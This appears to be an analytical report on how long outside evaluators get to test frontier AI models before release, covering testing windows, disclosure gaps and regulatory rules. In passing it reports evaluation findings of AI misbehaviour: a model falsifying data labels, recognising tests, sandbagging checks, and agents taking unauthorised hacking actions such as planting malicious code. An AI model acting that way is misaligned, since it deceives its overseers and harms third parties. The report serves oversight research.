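Until then, the record should quote both figures and give a range of 14 to 24 days. The lower limit is 14 because OpenAI may have counted both the first and the last day. Averaging the two figures would give 18 days, which neither organisation reported.

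### Claude Sonnet 4.5: one week or less?

Charnock and colleagues give two figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one week and "less than a week", which are easier to reconcile. The paper cites Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* for both, so they are two descriptions of the same evidence.

Both descriptions of UK AISI's testing can be right. UK AISI received its early snapshot on Monday 22 September 2025, seven days before the launch. It had less than a week for testing because it had to finish in time for Anthropic to include its findings in the card. The seven days included only five business days. The record should therefore give seven days for the access window and "less than seven" for active testing.

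Apollo's testing time is harder to check. The card covers its work in a separate section, but miclchen gives no access date for Apollo, so an analyst shouldn't assume that it also started on 22 September.

### miclchen's list as a source

Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for miclchen's list, so some quotations may be invented. Most entries quote a passage and name the document it comes from, so readers can check them. miclchen spot-checked some entries but doesn't say which, so a reader has to treat each one as unchecked. Opus 4.6 also researched its own entry, though the entry doesn't look slanted.

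A few figures lack a supporting quotation. The GPT-5 entry gives two weeks for a team that tested prompt injection, but its only quotation about red-teaming is about Microsoft's team, which spent "several weeks". In the Opus 4.6 entry, miclchen writes that Apollo has indicated it tested for less time than passed between its access and the launch, which was 12 days from the first checkpoint and 10 from the second. The system card gives no duration for Apollo, so this would be a useful upper limit, but an analyst should find Apollo's statement before using it.

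At least one citation appears to be wrong. miclchen cites "Stein et al., fn. 1" for the claim that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. The same sentence is in the first footnote of the paper by Charnock and colleagues, none of whom is named Stein. That paper cites a "Stosz et al." for AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that miclchen also lists, so someone may have mixed up the names. Another paper could have the same sentence in its first footnote, but that seems unlikely.

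The mistake doesn't change the duration, but someone compiling another list could cite "Stein et al." and Charnock and colleagues as two separate sources for it. Both citations lead to the same footnote, which relies on Anthropic's card.

The list also leaves out many models, because miclchen includes only those with a specific or approximate duration. (The exception is GPT-4, whose length of access is listed as unknown.) miclchen warns that the listed models may not represent the whole industry. Eight of the thirteen entries are for OpenAI launches, four for Anthropic's and one for Google's, so an average of the list would mostly describe OpenAI.

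miclchen's list may leave out some pre-release testing windows. METR lists eight reports from September 2024 to November 2025 that it marks as partnerships with developers, and six of them have a matching entry in miclchen's list. The other two cover the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet together with o1. METR's list doesn't show whether METR did that work before release, so these two reports may or may not represent missing windows.

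The list is a good index to the original documents, but it can't replace them.

### What a blank can mean

Even when a model has a stated testing duration, its record can have large gaps. OpenAI named five outside organisations that tested o3 and o4-mini or received them for testing: METR, Apollo Research, the security company Pattern Labs, and the US and UK government institutes. It gave a duration only for METR. It described what the government institutes would test, including hacking and biology, but not when they had access.

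A blank can also mean that an evaluator had no access before release, as with METR's reports on DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The table gives a suitable entry for each case.

| Situation | Example | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator had early access for an undisclosed time | UK AISI and o3 | "Not disclosed" |
| The evaluator worked without the developer, after release | METR and DeepSeek-R1 | "No early access" |
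| The press reported that the evaluator had no early access | UK AISI and Claude Mythos 5.1 | "Reportedly none", with the source |
| Nobody has said whether any outsider tested the model | An obscure model with no system card | "Unknown" |

Only the last of these entries describes the model as a whole. METR had no early access to DeepSeek-R1, but another organisation might have.

Government tests can be especially hard to document because outsiders may not even know the terms of access. The Trump administration has disclosed little about its framework for testing models, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that this is a growing concern.

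Missing disclosures also limit research on what companies do with test results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports, which contained 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of those findings (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. A company that fixed a problem without disclosing the fix would count as not having responded, so the share of findings that companies ignored could be much lower.

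### Cards that change after launch

A system card can include tests run long after the model's release. OpenAI added a section to the o3 card on 24 April 2026, a year after the model came out, on how well a monitor can detect bad behaviour by reading o3's reasoning. The monitor was GPT-5, which OpenAI released nearly four months after o3, and one of the test methods comes from a 2026 paper. An analyst who treated everything in the card as pre-release testing would wrongly include this work.

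One sentence in the added section also misidentifies the model under test as GPT-5.2 Thinking, probably because OpenAI copied the text from another card. The publication date on the web page must also be wrong, because the card compares o3 with o1, which OpenAI didn't release until December 2024. OpenAI also offers the *o3 and o4-mini system card* as a PDF, which an analyst can compare with the web page to look for other changes.

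Anthropic revised the Claude Opus 4.6 card four times in the month after its launch on 5 February 2026. Most changes were small, but one involved new tests. In March, an improved check for cheating flagged 11 answers on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Anthropic reran those problems with the leaked answers blocked, and the model still got eight right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57% and now includes results from tests run after the launch.

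Developers can also publish important documents after launch. Anthropic published its sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, five days after launch, and then added a link to it in the card. An analyst should save a dated copy of the card on launch day and check the card again later, since either version alone can mislead.

### UK AISI and Claude Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners and Claude Fable 5.1 for general use. The two share one underlying model, as do Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

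Citing people familiar with the matter, the Financial Times had reported by 9 September that Anthropic declined to give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI for testing before launch, although comparable US organisations got access. The newspaper described this as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before release, and reported that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among US companies.

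Many other outlets covered the story, but they mostly repeated the Financial Times. The Next Web said in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* that it had not verified the report. According to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Bloomberg also reported in October that Anthropic had not shared "its Mythos model" with UK AISI. That may be independent confirmation, but Stan doesn't say which version the report was about, and UK AISI had tested earlier Mythos models.

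Anthropic gave no public explanation at the time and didn't answer ITPro's questions for *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A spokesperson for the UK government's Cabinet Office neither confirmed nor denied the report, but told ITPro that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. If UK AISI had tested Mythos 5.1, this would have been an obvious time to mention it, so the basic claim that Anthropic withheld access is probably true.

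Anthropic's reason is much less clear. One possibility is pressure from the US government. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) cites a later Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with UK AISI until US officials had reviewed them. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), reported that the White House wanted to secure US systems first.

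A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, it could explain what happened with Mythos 5.1. But GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1, and UK AISI tested it before release. Both can be true if US officials finished reviewing Astra early enough for UK AISI to test it, but nobody has published the dates of that review.

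Another possibility is a safety incident. In August, UK AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 hacking test runs, and 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Ticong reported that Anthropic then paused some outside hacking evaluations. The pause might have included UK AISI's work on Mythos 5.1, but no source makes that connection. The pause also wouldn't explain why US organisations got access, unless they ran other kinds of tests or had better containment.

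Limits on foreign customers don't explain the decision by themselves. Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, and UK AISI was still able to test it.

The US government reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would keep its early access. He said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

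Several facts about Mythos 5.1 are still unconfirmed:

- whether UK AISI asked for the model and Anthropic refused, or Anthropic never offered it
- why Anthropic withheld it
- which US organisations tested it before launch, and for how long
- whether UK AISI received it later

If UK AISI did receive the model after release, its pre-release access window would still be zero. An error in ITPro's coverage could also put a wrong date in the record. ITPro wrote that UK AISI got access to Mythos 5 when it launched in April, but the April model was Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5 came out in June.

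### How far the gaps can move an average

The average of the published durations may not be a fair estimate for all models, because developers and evaluators probably have reasons for publishing some and not others. A developer may be happier to publish a long testing time, as OpenAI did when it announced six months of safety work on GPT-4. If developers usually disclose long testing times and omit short ones, the published average is too high.

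Evaluators may instead be more likely to report short testing periods. METR's mentions of "only three weeks" with o3 and a "single week" with Claude 3.7 seem to be warnings about how much METR could do in that time. An evaluator that had plenty of time has less reason to mention it. If most published durations come from such warnings, their average is too low. Both biases could affect the same list, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

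Suppose there are ten models, each with one outside evaluator. Six have known access windows of 7, 8, 10, 15, 21 and 29 days, the last being Heron's. These add up to 90 days, an average of 15. The other four windows are unknown. If *u* is their average length, the average for all ten models is:

(90 + 4*u*) / 10 = 9 + 0.4*u*

| Average of the four unknown windows | Average of all ten | Error in the visible average of 15 |
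|---|---|---|
| 0 days (no early access) | 9 days | 6 days too high |
| 5 days | 11 days | 4 days too high |
| 15 days | 15 days | None |
| 40 days | 25 days | 10 days too low |
| 60 days | 33 days | 18 days too low |

Testing windows are known for only six of the ten models. If no window is longer than 60 days, the average for all ten could be anywhere from 9 to 33 days. Without that maximum, the average has no upper limit. The median is 12.5 days for the six known models and must be between 7.5 and 25 days for all ten, however long the four unknown windows are.

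The first row also raises the question of whether to count models that no outsider tested. If outsiders had no early access to the four models, evaluators who did get access had an average of 15 days, but the average across all models, counting those four as zero, was nine days. Both figures are correct, so an analyst should say which one a chart shows.

Even partial evidence about the missing models can narrow the range for the average. If access dates, reports and launch dates showed that each of the four unknown windows lasted between 5 and 25 days, the average for all ten would be between 11 and 19 days, a range a third as wide as the original.

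## Does the record show that testing time has shrunk?

The record partly supports the best-known claim about testing time. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI gave people only days to test its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI's outside red-teaming did take longer for GPT-4 than for any later model with known dates. But the time that individual evaluators get has both risen and fallen since 2024, and there are too few figures from 2026 to show a trend.

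### The report and OpenAI's reply

The newspaper published its report on 11 April, five days before OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, says the report cited eight people familiar with the matter. They said that staff and outside groups recently had just days for their evaluations and that testing had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week. The word "reckless" in its title comes from a current tester.

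The newspaper's sources also complained about what OpenAI tested. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, they alleged that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then kept developing the models, which a former technical employee called bad practice. They also alleged that OpenAI had promised special tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but had run them only on older and weaker models. Those tests are slow because they need custom datasets, extra training of the model and outside experts.

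OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models. It also said that no common standard requires the extra training, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did.

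The checkpoint allegation is the easiest to check, and OpenAI's system cards confirm it. OpenAI tested a near-final version of o1 for dangerous capabilities, and METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. OpenAI disputed only whether this mattered. The practice has continued. In September 2026, OpenAI described the version of GPT-6 Astra that Apollo Research tested as "near-final".

OpenAI has since done more, but not all, of the special tests. It ran its hardest biology tests on a version of Astra that didn't refuse requests. But it still relied partly on earlier studies of how much AI helps people in a laboratory, and wrote that further studies might change its conclusion.

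The claim that testers had "days" is harder to judge. METR had more than a week with o3 by both OpenAI's figure and its own, but that time was with earlier checkpoints, and no other o3 tester's time is public. A tester who received only the launch version could easily have had less than a week. METR's seven days with GPT-4.5, two months before the newspaper's report, fit the claim well.

### Six months of what?

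The six months for GPT-4 and the days for o3 aren't comparable, because the six months cover OpenAI's whole effort to make GPT-4 safer, including training, while the days for o3 are how long particular testers had. For Heron, the developer tested for 67 days and the outside evaluator for ten. Comparing those two figures in the same way would suggest that testing time had fallen by 85%, even though both come from the same launch.

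Even for GPT-4, six months was a maximum. Windows Central reported that testers had "up to" that long.

It's fairer to compare OpenAI's whole outside red-teaming effort for GPT-4 with those for later models. Outside red-teamers had access to GPT-4o for 64 to 73 days before launch. They had versions of o1-preview for 33 to 42 days, if the "early August" start date means the first ten days of the month, and versions of o1 for 35 to 65 days. Four private organisations had GPT-5.6 for 36 days before its general release.

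Testing of GPT-4 almost certainly lasted longer than the 73 days for GPT-4o. The only start date on record for GPT-4 is August 2022, when OpenAI began recruiting testers. For testing to have lasted only 73 days, the first recruits would have had to wait until 31 December for access. That is very unlikely, because OpenAI had finished the main training in August and described several rounds of outside testing.

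All of that decline happened by September 2024. Testing windows have stayed roughly the same length since o1-preview. However, the GPT-5.6 figure covers only testing by jailbreak specialists, and it would have been 23 days without the limited preview that the US government requested.

The ideal comparison would be between METR's time with GPT-4, whose testing was supposedly long, and its time with later models. METR published a report on GPT-4 in March 2023, but miclchen found no stated length of access for any outsider who tested that model.

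One detail about GPT-4 does support longer testing. A source quoted by Windows Central said testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. However, those testers were working out their methods as they went, and the person who made the discovery may have joined late. An evaluator with a finished set of tests might find the same capabilities on the second day.

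### The same evaluators over time

A useful series keeps the evaluator and the developer the same, because evaluators run different kinds of tests and developers set different access rules. Only two such series have at least three known durations.

| Series | Model and launch | Access window | Active testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on OpenAI | o1-preview, September 2024 | 17 days for any version, 9 for o1-preview itself | Up to 14 days, or 6 | OpenAI's system card |
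| METR on OpenAI | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days | Up to 7 days | METR, miclchen |
| METR on OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 14 days or more | 14 to 24 days | miclchen |
| METR on OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | 28 days | About three weeks | METR, miclchen |
| METR on OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 15 days | 8 to 15 days | miclchen |
| METR on OpenAI | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | No METR report | No METR report | METR |
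| METR on OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | METR |
| METR on OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No METR report | No METR report | METR |
| UK AISI on Claude | Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 7 days | Less than 7 days | miclchen |
| UK AISI on Claude | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 11 days or more | 7 to 11 days | miclchen |
| UK AISI on Claude | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | At least 3 working days | 3 working days | miclchen |
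| UK AISI on Claude | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Reportedly none | Reportedly none | ITPro |

The length of METR's access to OpenAI's models shows no consistent trend. It increased from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 and then decreased, so the change depends on the starting model. By November 2025, access had doubled since GPT-4.5 but nearly halved since GPT-5. The first known window was 17 days, and the last was 15.

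GPT-5 is also a poor baseline, because METR used that evaluation to try new methods. It had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions about the model, and used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR called the evaluation "a big step forward" in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The next model would probably have needed less time even if OpenAI had been in no hurry.

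UK AISI's testing time fell by at least half between the last two models in its series. It had at most five working days for Claude Sonnet 4.5, between six and eight for Opus 4.5, and three for Opus 4.6. But this is only one comparison, and if the three lengths had come in random order, the last would have been the shortest one time in three.

The US government's institute, CAISI, had one week to test Opus 4.5 and one week to test Opus 4.6, according to the passages that miclchen quotes. If Anthropic had cut testing time for all outside testers, CAISI's time should have fallen too.

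Mythos 5.1 shouldn't count as a further drop in testing time. Anthropic's reported decision to withhold it was about who could test the model, and UK AISI's entry in the series would be zero however much time other testers had.

### The gap in 2026

METR's durations for OpenAI models stop in November 2025. As of 20 November 2026, its list of reports included only one later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR didn't disclose how long it had access to that model. The list had no report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, although one could still follow.

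The record for Claude models has a similar gap. Anthropic wrote that METR tested Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, but METR's list has no report on either. miclchen's list runs to late April 2026 but has no entry for Mythos Preview, which came out on 7 April.

A few 2026 durations are available from other pairs of evaluators and developers. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for about a week. Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra for three days, but had fast access to a version with readable reasoning on only two of them. METR had Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days. These windows are short, but only METR's can be compared with an earlier figure. Most of METR's work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet took a single week in 2025, so its time with Anthropic's models may have roughly doubled. The comparison is inexact because the 2025 figure measures time spent working, while the 2026 figure measures time with access.

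UK AISI also tested Astra and warned that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It couldn't finish its tests of whether the model can evade monitoring while working as an agent. OpenAI's card doesn't give the number of days that UK AISI, SecureBio or Irregular spent on Astra.

### Which versions of the claim hold up

The best-supported version of the claim that testing time has shrunk is that OpenAI's outside red-teaming became shorter after GPT-4. The evidence covers five launches, but four are similar to one another, so the conclusion depends on GPT-4 being different. No comparable record exists for Anthropic.

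Outside evaluators often get a week or less. METR did with GPT-4.5, UK AISI with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and Apollo with Astra. These four cases come from two developers, and SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5 is nearly a fifth. But these cases alone don't show that the windows have shrunk. The only access time from before September 2024 stated in miclchen's list is the "number of weeks" that outside testers had with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. That was more than a week, but the figure is vague, and the list has no later Google model to compare it with.

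The record doesn't support a general decline in evaluators' time since September 2024. METR's five testing windows for OpenAI's models show no clear trend, and UK AISI's three for Claude got longer once and shorter once. The phrase "from six months to days" is wrong as a description of how much testing time changed, either at OpenAI or across the industry.

Developers' own testing is the largest gap in the record. The Financial Times' sources included developers' staff, and the claim that testing time has shrunk may well be true of internal tests. But developers have published almost nothing to show when those tests began, except for GPT-4, for which OpenAI disclosed when training ended. So a company could have halved its internal testing since 2023 without changing any figure in the table.

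### Competition and haste

The Financial Times' sources said testing had shrunk because OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The pace of releases makes this plausible. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. It previewed GPT-5.6 after 64 days and launched Astra 69 days after that. Six months of testing for Astra would have had to start in early March, before GPT-5.5 was out.

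But competition can't explain the whole series. OpenAI faced much the same rivals in August 2025 as in February, yet it gave METR four times as long with GPT-5 as with GPT-4.5. Haste is a better explanation for the three days UK AISI had with Opus 4.6, because Anthropic acknowledged in the model card that its staff were under time pressure. But CAISI's testing time stayed at a week, which suggests that the schedule was not the only factor even there.

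A long testing period doesn't rule out haste either. GPT-4o's red-teamers had more than two months, but Windows Central cites an earlier report that OpenAI left its safety team little time to test the model. According to a source in that report, the company planned the launch party before it knew whether GPT-4o was safe. Both accounts can be true, since a team may not get the final version until the last week of a long programme, and the programme's dates wouldn't show that.

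### Faster tests

OpenAI's explanation was that automated tests need less time. Apollo's three days with Astra show how much an evaluator can now do. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Apollo also did 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause, and found no falsified labels. If Apollo had done only 100 runs of the original task, it would have had about a one-in-six chance of seeing the behaviour.

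More runs didn't help with Apollo's main problem, which was that Astra often recognised it was being tested. At the highest reasoning effort, about half the samples included a statement to that effect. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly for this reason and partly because the evaluation window was limited.

UK AISI had a similar difficulty. It had enough time to design a new test for Astra and find a serious problem, but not to work out what the result meant. The test was a simulated hacking exercise that appears to give the model internet access by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took out-of-scope actions in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to get malicious code into other people's software. UK AISI couldn't tell whether Astra would do this in reality or acted only because it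 suspected a simulation, and it was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card.

Some automated tests are also getting longer, because stronger models can work alone for longer. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser without expert help. Astra took 29 hours to succeed against a build that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. An evaluator with three days could run many such attempts at once, but would have little time to learn from the failures and try again.

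Computing time doesn't show whether testing has shrunk. OpenAI reported 200,000 GPU hours for part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra, compared with more than 700,000 for GPT-5.6. It counted only the computing used by the model under attack and said its attack methods had become more efficient, so the lower number could mean less testing or better testing.

Automation is most convincing as an explanation for the fall in testing time after GPT-4. OpenAI was inventing much of its testing process in 2022, and later teams could reuse it. Testers have also gained experience. OpenAI wrote that the four private organisations that attacked Astra's safeguards had worked on several launches and knew OpenAI's policies and systems. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI didn't say when they did this work, so readers can't tell how much of the result was due to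 the safeguards and how much to a possible lack of time.

### Smaller steps between models

A developer that releases models more often usually changes less each time, and a small change may need less testing. This probably best explains METR's shorter window with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR described the model as an "on-trend improvement" over GPT-5 and could build on its analysis from three months earlier.

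The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows how big an improvement a model is until they have tested it. METR itself warned that it couldn't rule out a sudden break in the trend. A developer that schedules a short test because it expects a small improvement will have little time to examine the model if the improvement turns out to be large.

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking, and it solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest real-world challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo still had only three days to test it, and UK AISI ran short of time. Both were mostly testing the model's alignment rather than its hacking, but a large jump in ability makes alignment testing more important.

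### Access that nobody reports

Evaluators may also have had earlier access that doesn't appear in the published windows. UK AISI, for example, had access to an undated early checkpoint of Opus 4.5. OpenAI built several of its alignment tests between Astra's training and launch, so it must have had some time with the model in that period, but it didn't date those tests.

The table can't show how much METR now learns outside the tests for individual launches. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier study of risks inside AI companies. METR therefore started with information it would once have had to gather during the test. METR also lists two broader risk assessments in 2026, one from February to March and the other from August to October. Staff who spend months studying a company learn a good deal about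 its models, but none of that time counts towards the window for a particular launch.

If this kind of access is growing, the published windows for 2026 understate outside testing more than the 2024 windows did. That growth would also explain why METR published fewer reports on single models in a year when it did more work with the companies. But whatever earlier access Apollo and UK AISI had, both said their time with Astra was limited.

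## What length do the rules ask for, and what must be disclosed?

People usually judge whether a testing time was too short by comparing it with 20 business days, or about four weeks. That figure comes from the EU's Code of Practice, and AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, has a similar one. The United States has its own framework, with a figure of 30 days. All three documents are voluntary, and each figure has qualifications that people can easily leave out when they quote it.

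| Rule | Length | Whose time |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | At least 20 business days, as an example that suits most risks and methods | The developer's own testers and outside evaluators |
| AEF-1 | At least 20 business days, "often necessary" for substantially novel systems | Outside evaluators |
| US framework | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The government |

### The EU Code

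The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Unlike the Act, which is binding, the Code is a "voluntary tool", according to its drafters' statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

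Developers who sign the Code commit to giving testers enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk and on how new the method is. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate in most cases. Charnock and colleagues wrote at one point in their January paper on evaluators' access that the Code "requires" at least 20 days, which is stronger than the Code's wording.

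The 20 days include design and analysis as well as access to the model. UK AISI designs its experiments before it receives a model, and an evaluator that works this way could spend 20 business days on an evaluation with only ten days of access. METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 may therefore have reached 20 business days, even though METR had the model for only ten. Its evaluation of GPT-5, with 17 to 21 business days of usable access, probably passed 20 once preparation is included.

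The Code also lets developers reuse earlier assessments that still apply, so testers may not spend all 20 days on the final checkpoint. A developer can skip outside evaluators altogether if the model is about as safe as an older one that it has already assessed, or if it searched and couldn't find anyone qualified. (The Code's example of a search is a public call lasting 20 business days, which is easy to confuse with the testing time.)

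The Code requires developers to disclose more than most system cards contain, but nearly all of it goes to the regulator, the European AI Office. Developers must send the office a Model Report that describes the "access and other resources" testers received. Under the Code, those resources include time, so a complete report should state how long testers had. The Code does not explicitly require the first or last day of testing, though it does require developers to report the start and end dates of serious incidents, or their best approximations.

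The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report has to justify the release, but it doesn't have to describe the testers' resources. The regulator might therefore not learn how long the testers had until three weeks after launch.

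Developers must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years and show it to the AI Office on request. They have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. The summary must cover the results and safeguards in general terms, and developers can remove sensitive commercial information. These provisions don't require them to publish testing dates.

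### AEF-1 and the US framework

miclchen quotes the sentence in AEF-1 that gives the 20 days. They are "often necessary" to carry out the various stages of an evaluation, when the system is substantially novel. A minor update to an existing model would fall outside that description, and "often" leaves room for exceptions even with a new one. The sentence is about length alone. An evaluator could follow it exactly without telling anybody when the work began or ended.

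The US framework comes from an executive order of June 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it asks participating developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before their first release to trusted partners. A full 30 days contains 20 to 22 business days, about the same as the EU's figure, but 30 days is the maximum, so a single day would also fit the wording. The period ends when partners get the model, so in a staged release like GPT-5.6's, it would end at the preview, 13 days before the general release.

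The framework applies to models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold, and the order does not publicly define these models. The group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the terms. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government released 132 pages of records in September but blacked out nearly everything of substance. Outsiders can't tell whether the framework requires anyone to record testing dates.

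### California, New York and Illinois

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) uses its title phrase to describe the approach behind California's SB 53, in which companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check that evidence. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Whether companies must disclose testing dates depends on the wording of each law.

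Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, quote three provisions that come close:

- **SB 53:** Developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
- **Illinois's SB 315, on frameworks:** Large developers publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.
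- **Illinois's SB 315, on audits:** Large developers hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply.

None of the three explicitly requires testing dates, though other parts of the laws might. A quarterly summary would at least give California a latest possible date for the assessment, which must have taken place before the summary arrived. An Illinois framework describes a company's general approach, not the tests run on a particular model. The audits could be more useful, because if a company committed in its framework to four weeks of outside testing, an auditor would need to see dates to check that it did so.

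New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53, but that doesn't show whether it requires developers to disclose testing dates. An analyst should quote the statute itself before writing that it does or doesn't.

### What developers would need to publish

Five facts about each evaluator's work would make most reconstruction unnecessary. For Heron, a complete disclosure might look like this, with some invented details:

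| Fact | Entry for Heron's outside evaluator |
|---|---|
| First access | 13 April 2026, to checkpoint 7 |
| Last test | 30 April |
| Checkpoint identity | The evaluator tested checkpoint 7, and users received checkpoint 9 |
| Later changes | Further training until 24 April, new safeguards on 6 May |
| Release stages | Staff on 27 April, general sale on 12 May |

Anyone could calculate from these entries that the access window was 29 days and that active testing lasted at most 17. They could also see that the evaluator never tested the released version or its safeguards. Adding the date of the first test would lower the maximum for active testing to 10 days.

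Developers and evaluators have already published most of these facts for one model or another. OpenAI published METR's access dates and last day of testing for o1-preview. METR has dated some of Anthropic's internal models by "the date most Anthropic employees could use them", a release stage that most system cards leave out. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* reproduces the METR chart with these dates.

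### Filing a model's fingerprint

Relying on a published date still means trusting whoever published it. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposed that a developer send an auditor a checkpoint's hash, then wait a fixed number of calendar days before staff could use the checkpoint for anything except safety testing. The hash would give the auditor a record of when the checkpoint existed.

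A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file, in this case the file of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Changing even one weight changes the hash, and nobody can recover the weights from it, so the developer can file the hash without revealing them. The auditor can later calculate the hash of the model in use. If it matches the filed hash, that exact model existed on the filing date.

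A legislature would set the wait, starting at 10 days. It could later rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to find. The rule would apply once any checkpoint in a model family was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

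Training could continue during the wait. annawang considered blocking it too, but thought developers would then set aside fewer checkpoints for testing.

If Heron's developer had filed the hash of the released version on 24 April, a 10-day wait would have ended on 4 May and a 90-day wait on 23 July. The filing would settle some of the questions that analysts now have to guess at:

| Question | With a filed hash |
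|---|---|
| When did the count start? | Settled by the filing date |
| Are these calendar or business days? | Settled, because the rule uses calendar days |
| Did the tested and released versions have the same weights? | Settled, if the auditor has the hashes of both |
| Did they have the same system prompt, tools and safeguards? | Open, because these aren't part of the weights |
| Did anyone run tests during the wait, and for how long? | Open |
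| When did outside evaluators get access? | Open |

Small late changes are the hardest problem. OpenAI called the last stage of o1's training "incremental", but it would still have produced a new hash. Under annawang's preferred wording, each new checkpoint needs its own wait, so a developer might put off a useful repair to avoid another delay. annawang also mentions the looser option of counting from a checkpoint that is "sufficiently similar / representative". Somebody would then have to decide what counts as similar, which is the same difficulty readers have with "representative" in the GPT-5.5 card.

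A date filed with an auditor would help analysts only if the auditor or the developer published it.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic has committed to a narrower wait of its own, 14 days between training a new frontier model and using it for AI research. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation that would, among other things, limit how fast AI systems can be used to build better ones. Under the proposal, a company would wait 60 to 90 days, according to Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

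| | annawang's proposal | Anthropic's wait |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The developer files the hash | Training ends |
| Length | 10 calendar days at first, possibly 90 later | 14 days |
| What has to wait | All internal use except safety testing | Capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful |
| Who sets it | A legislature | Anthropic, voluntarily |

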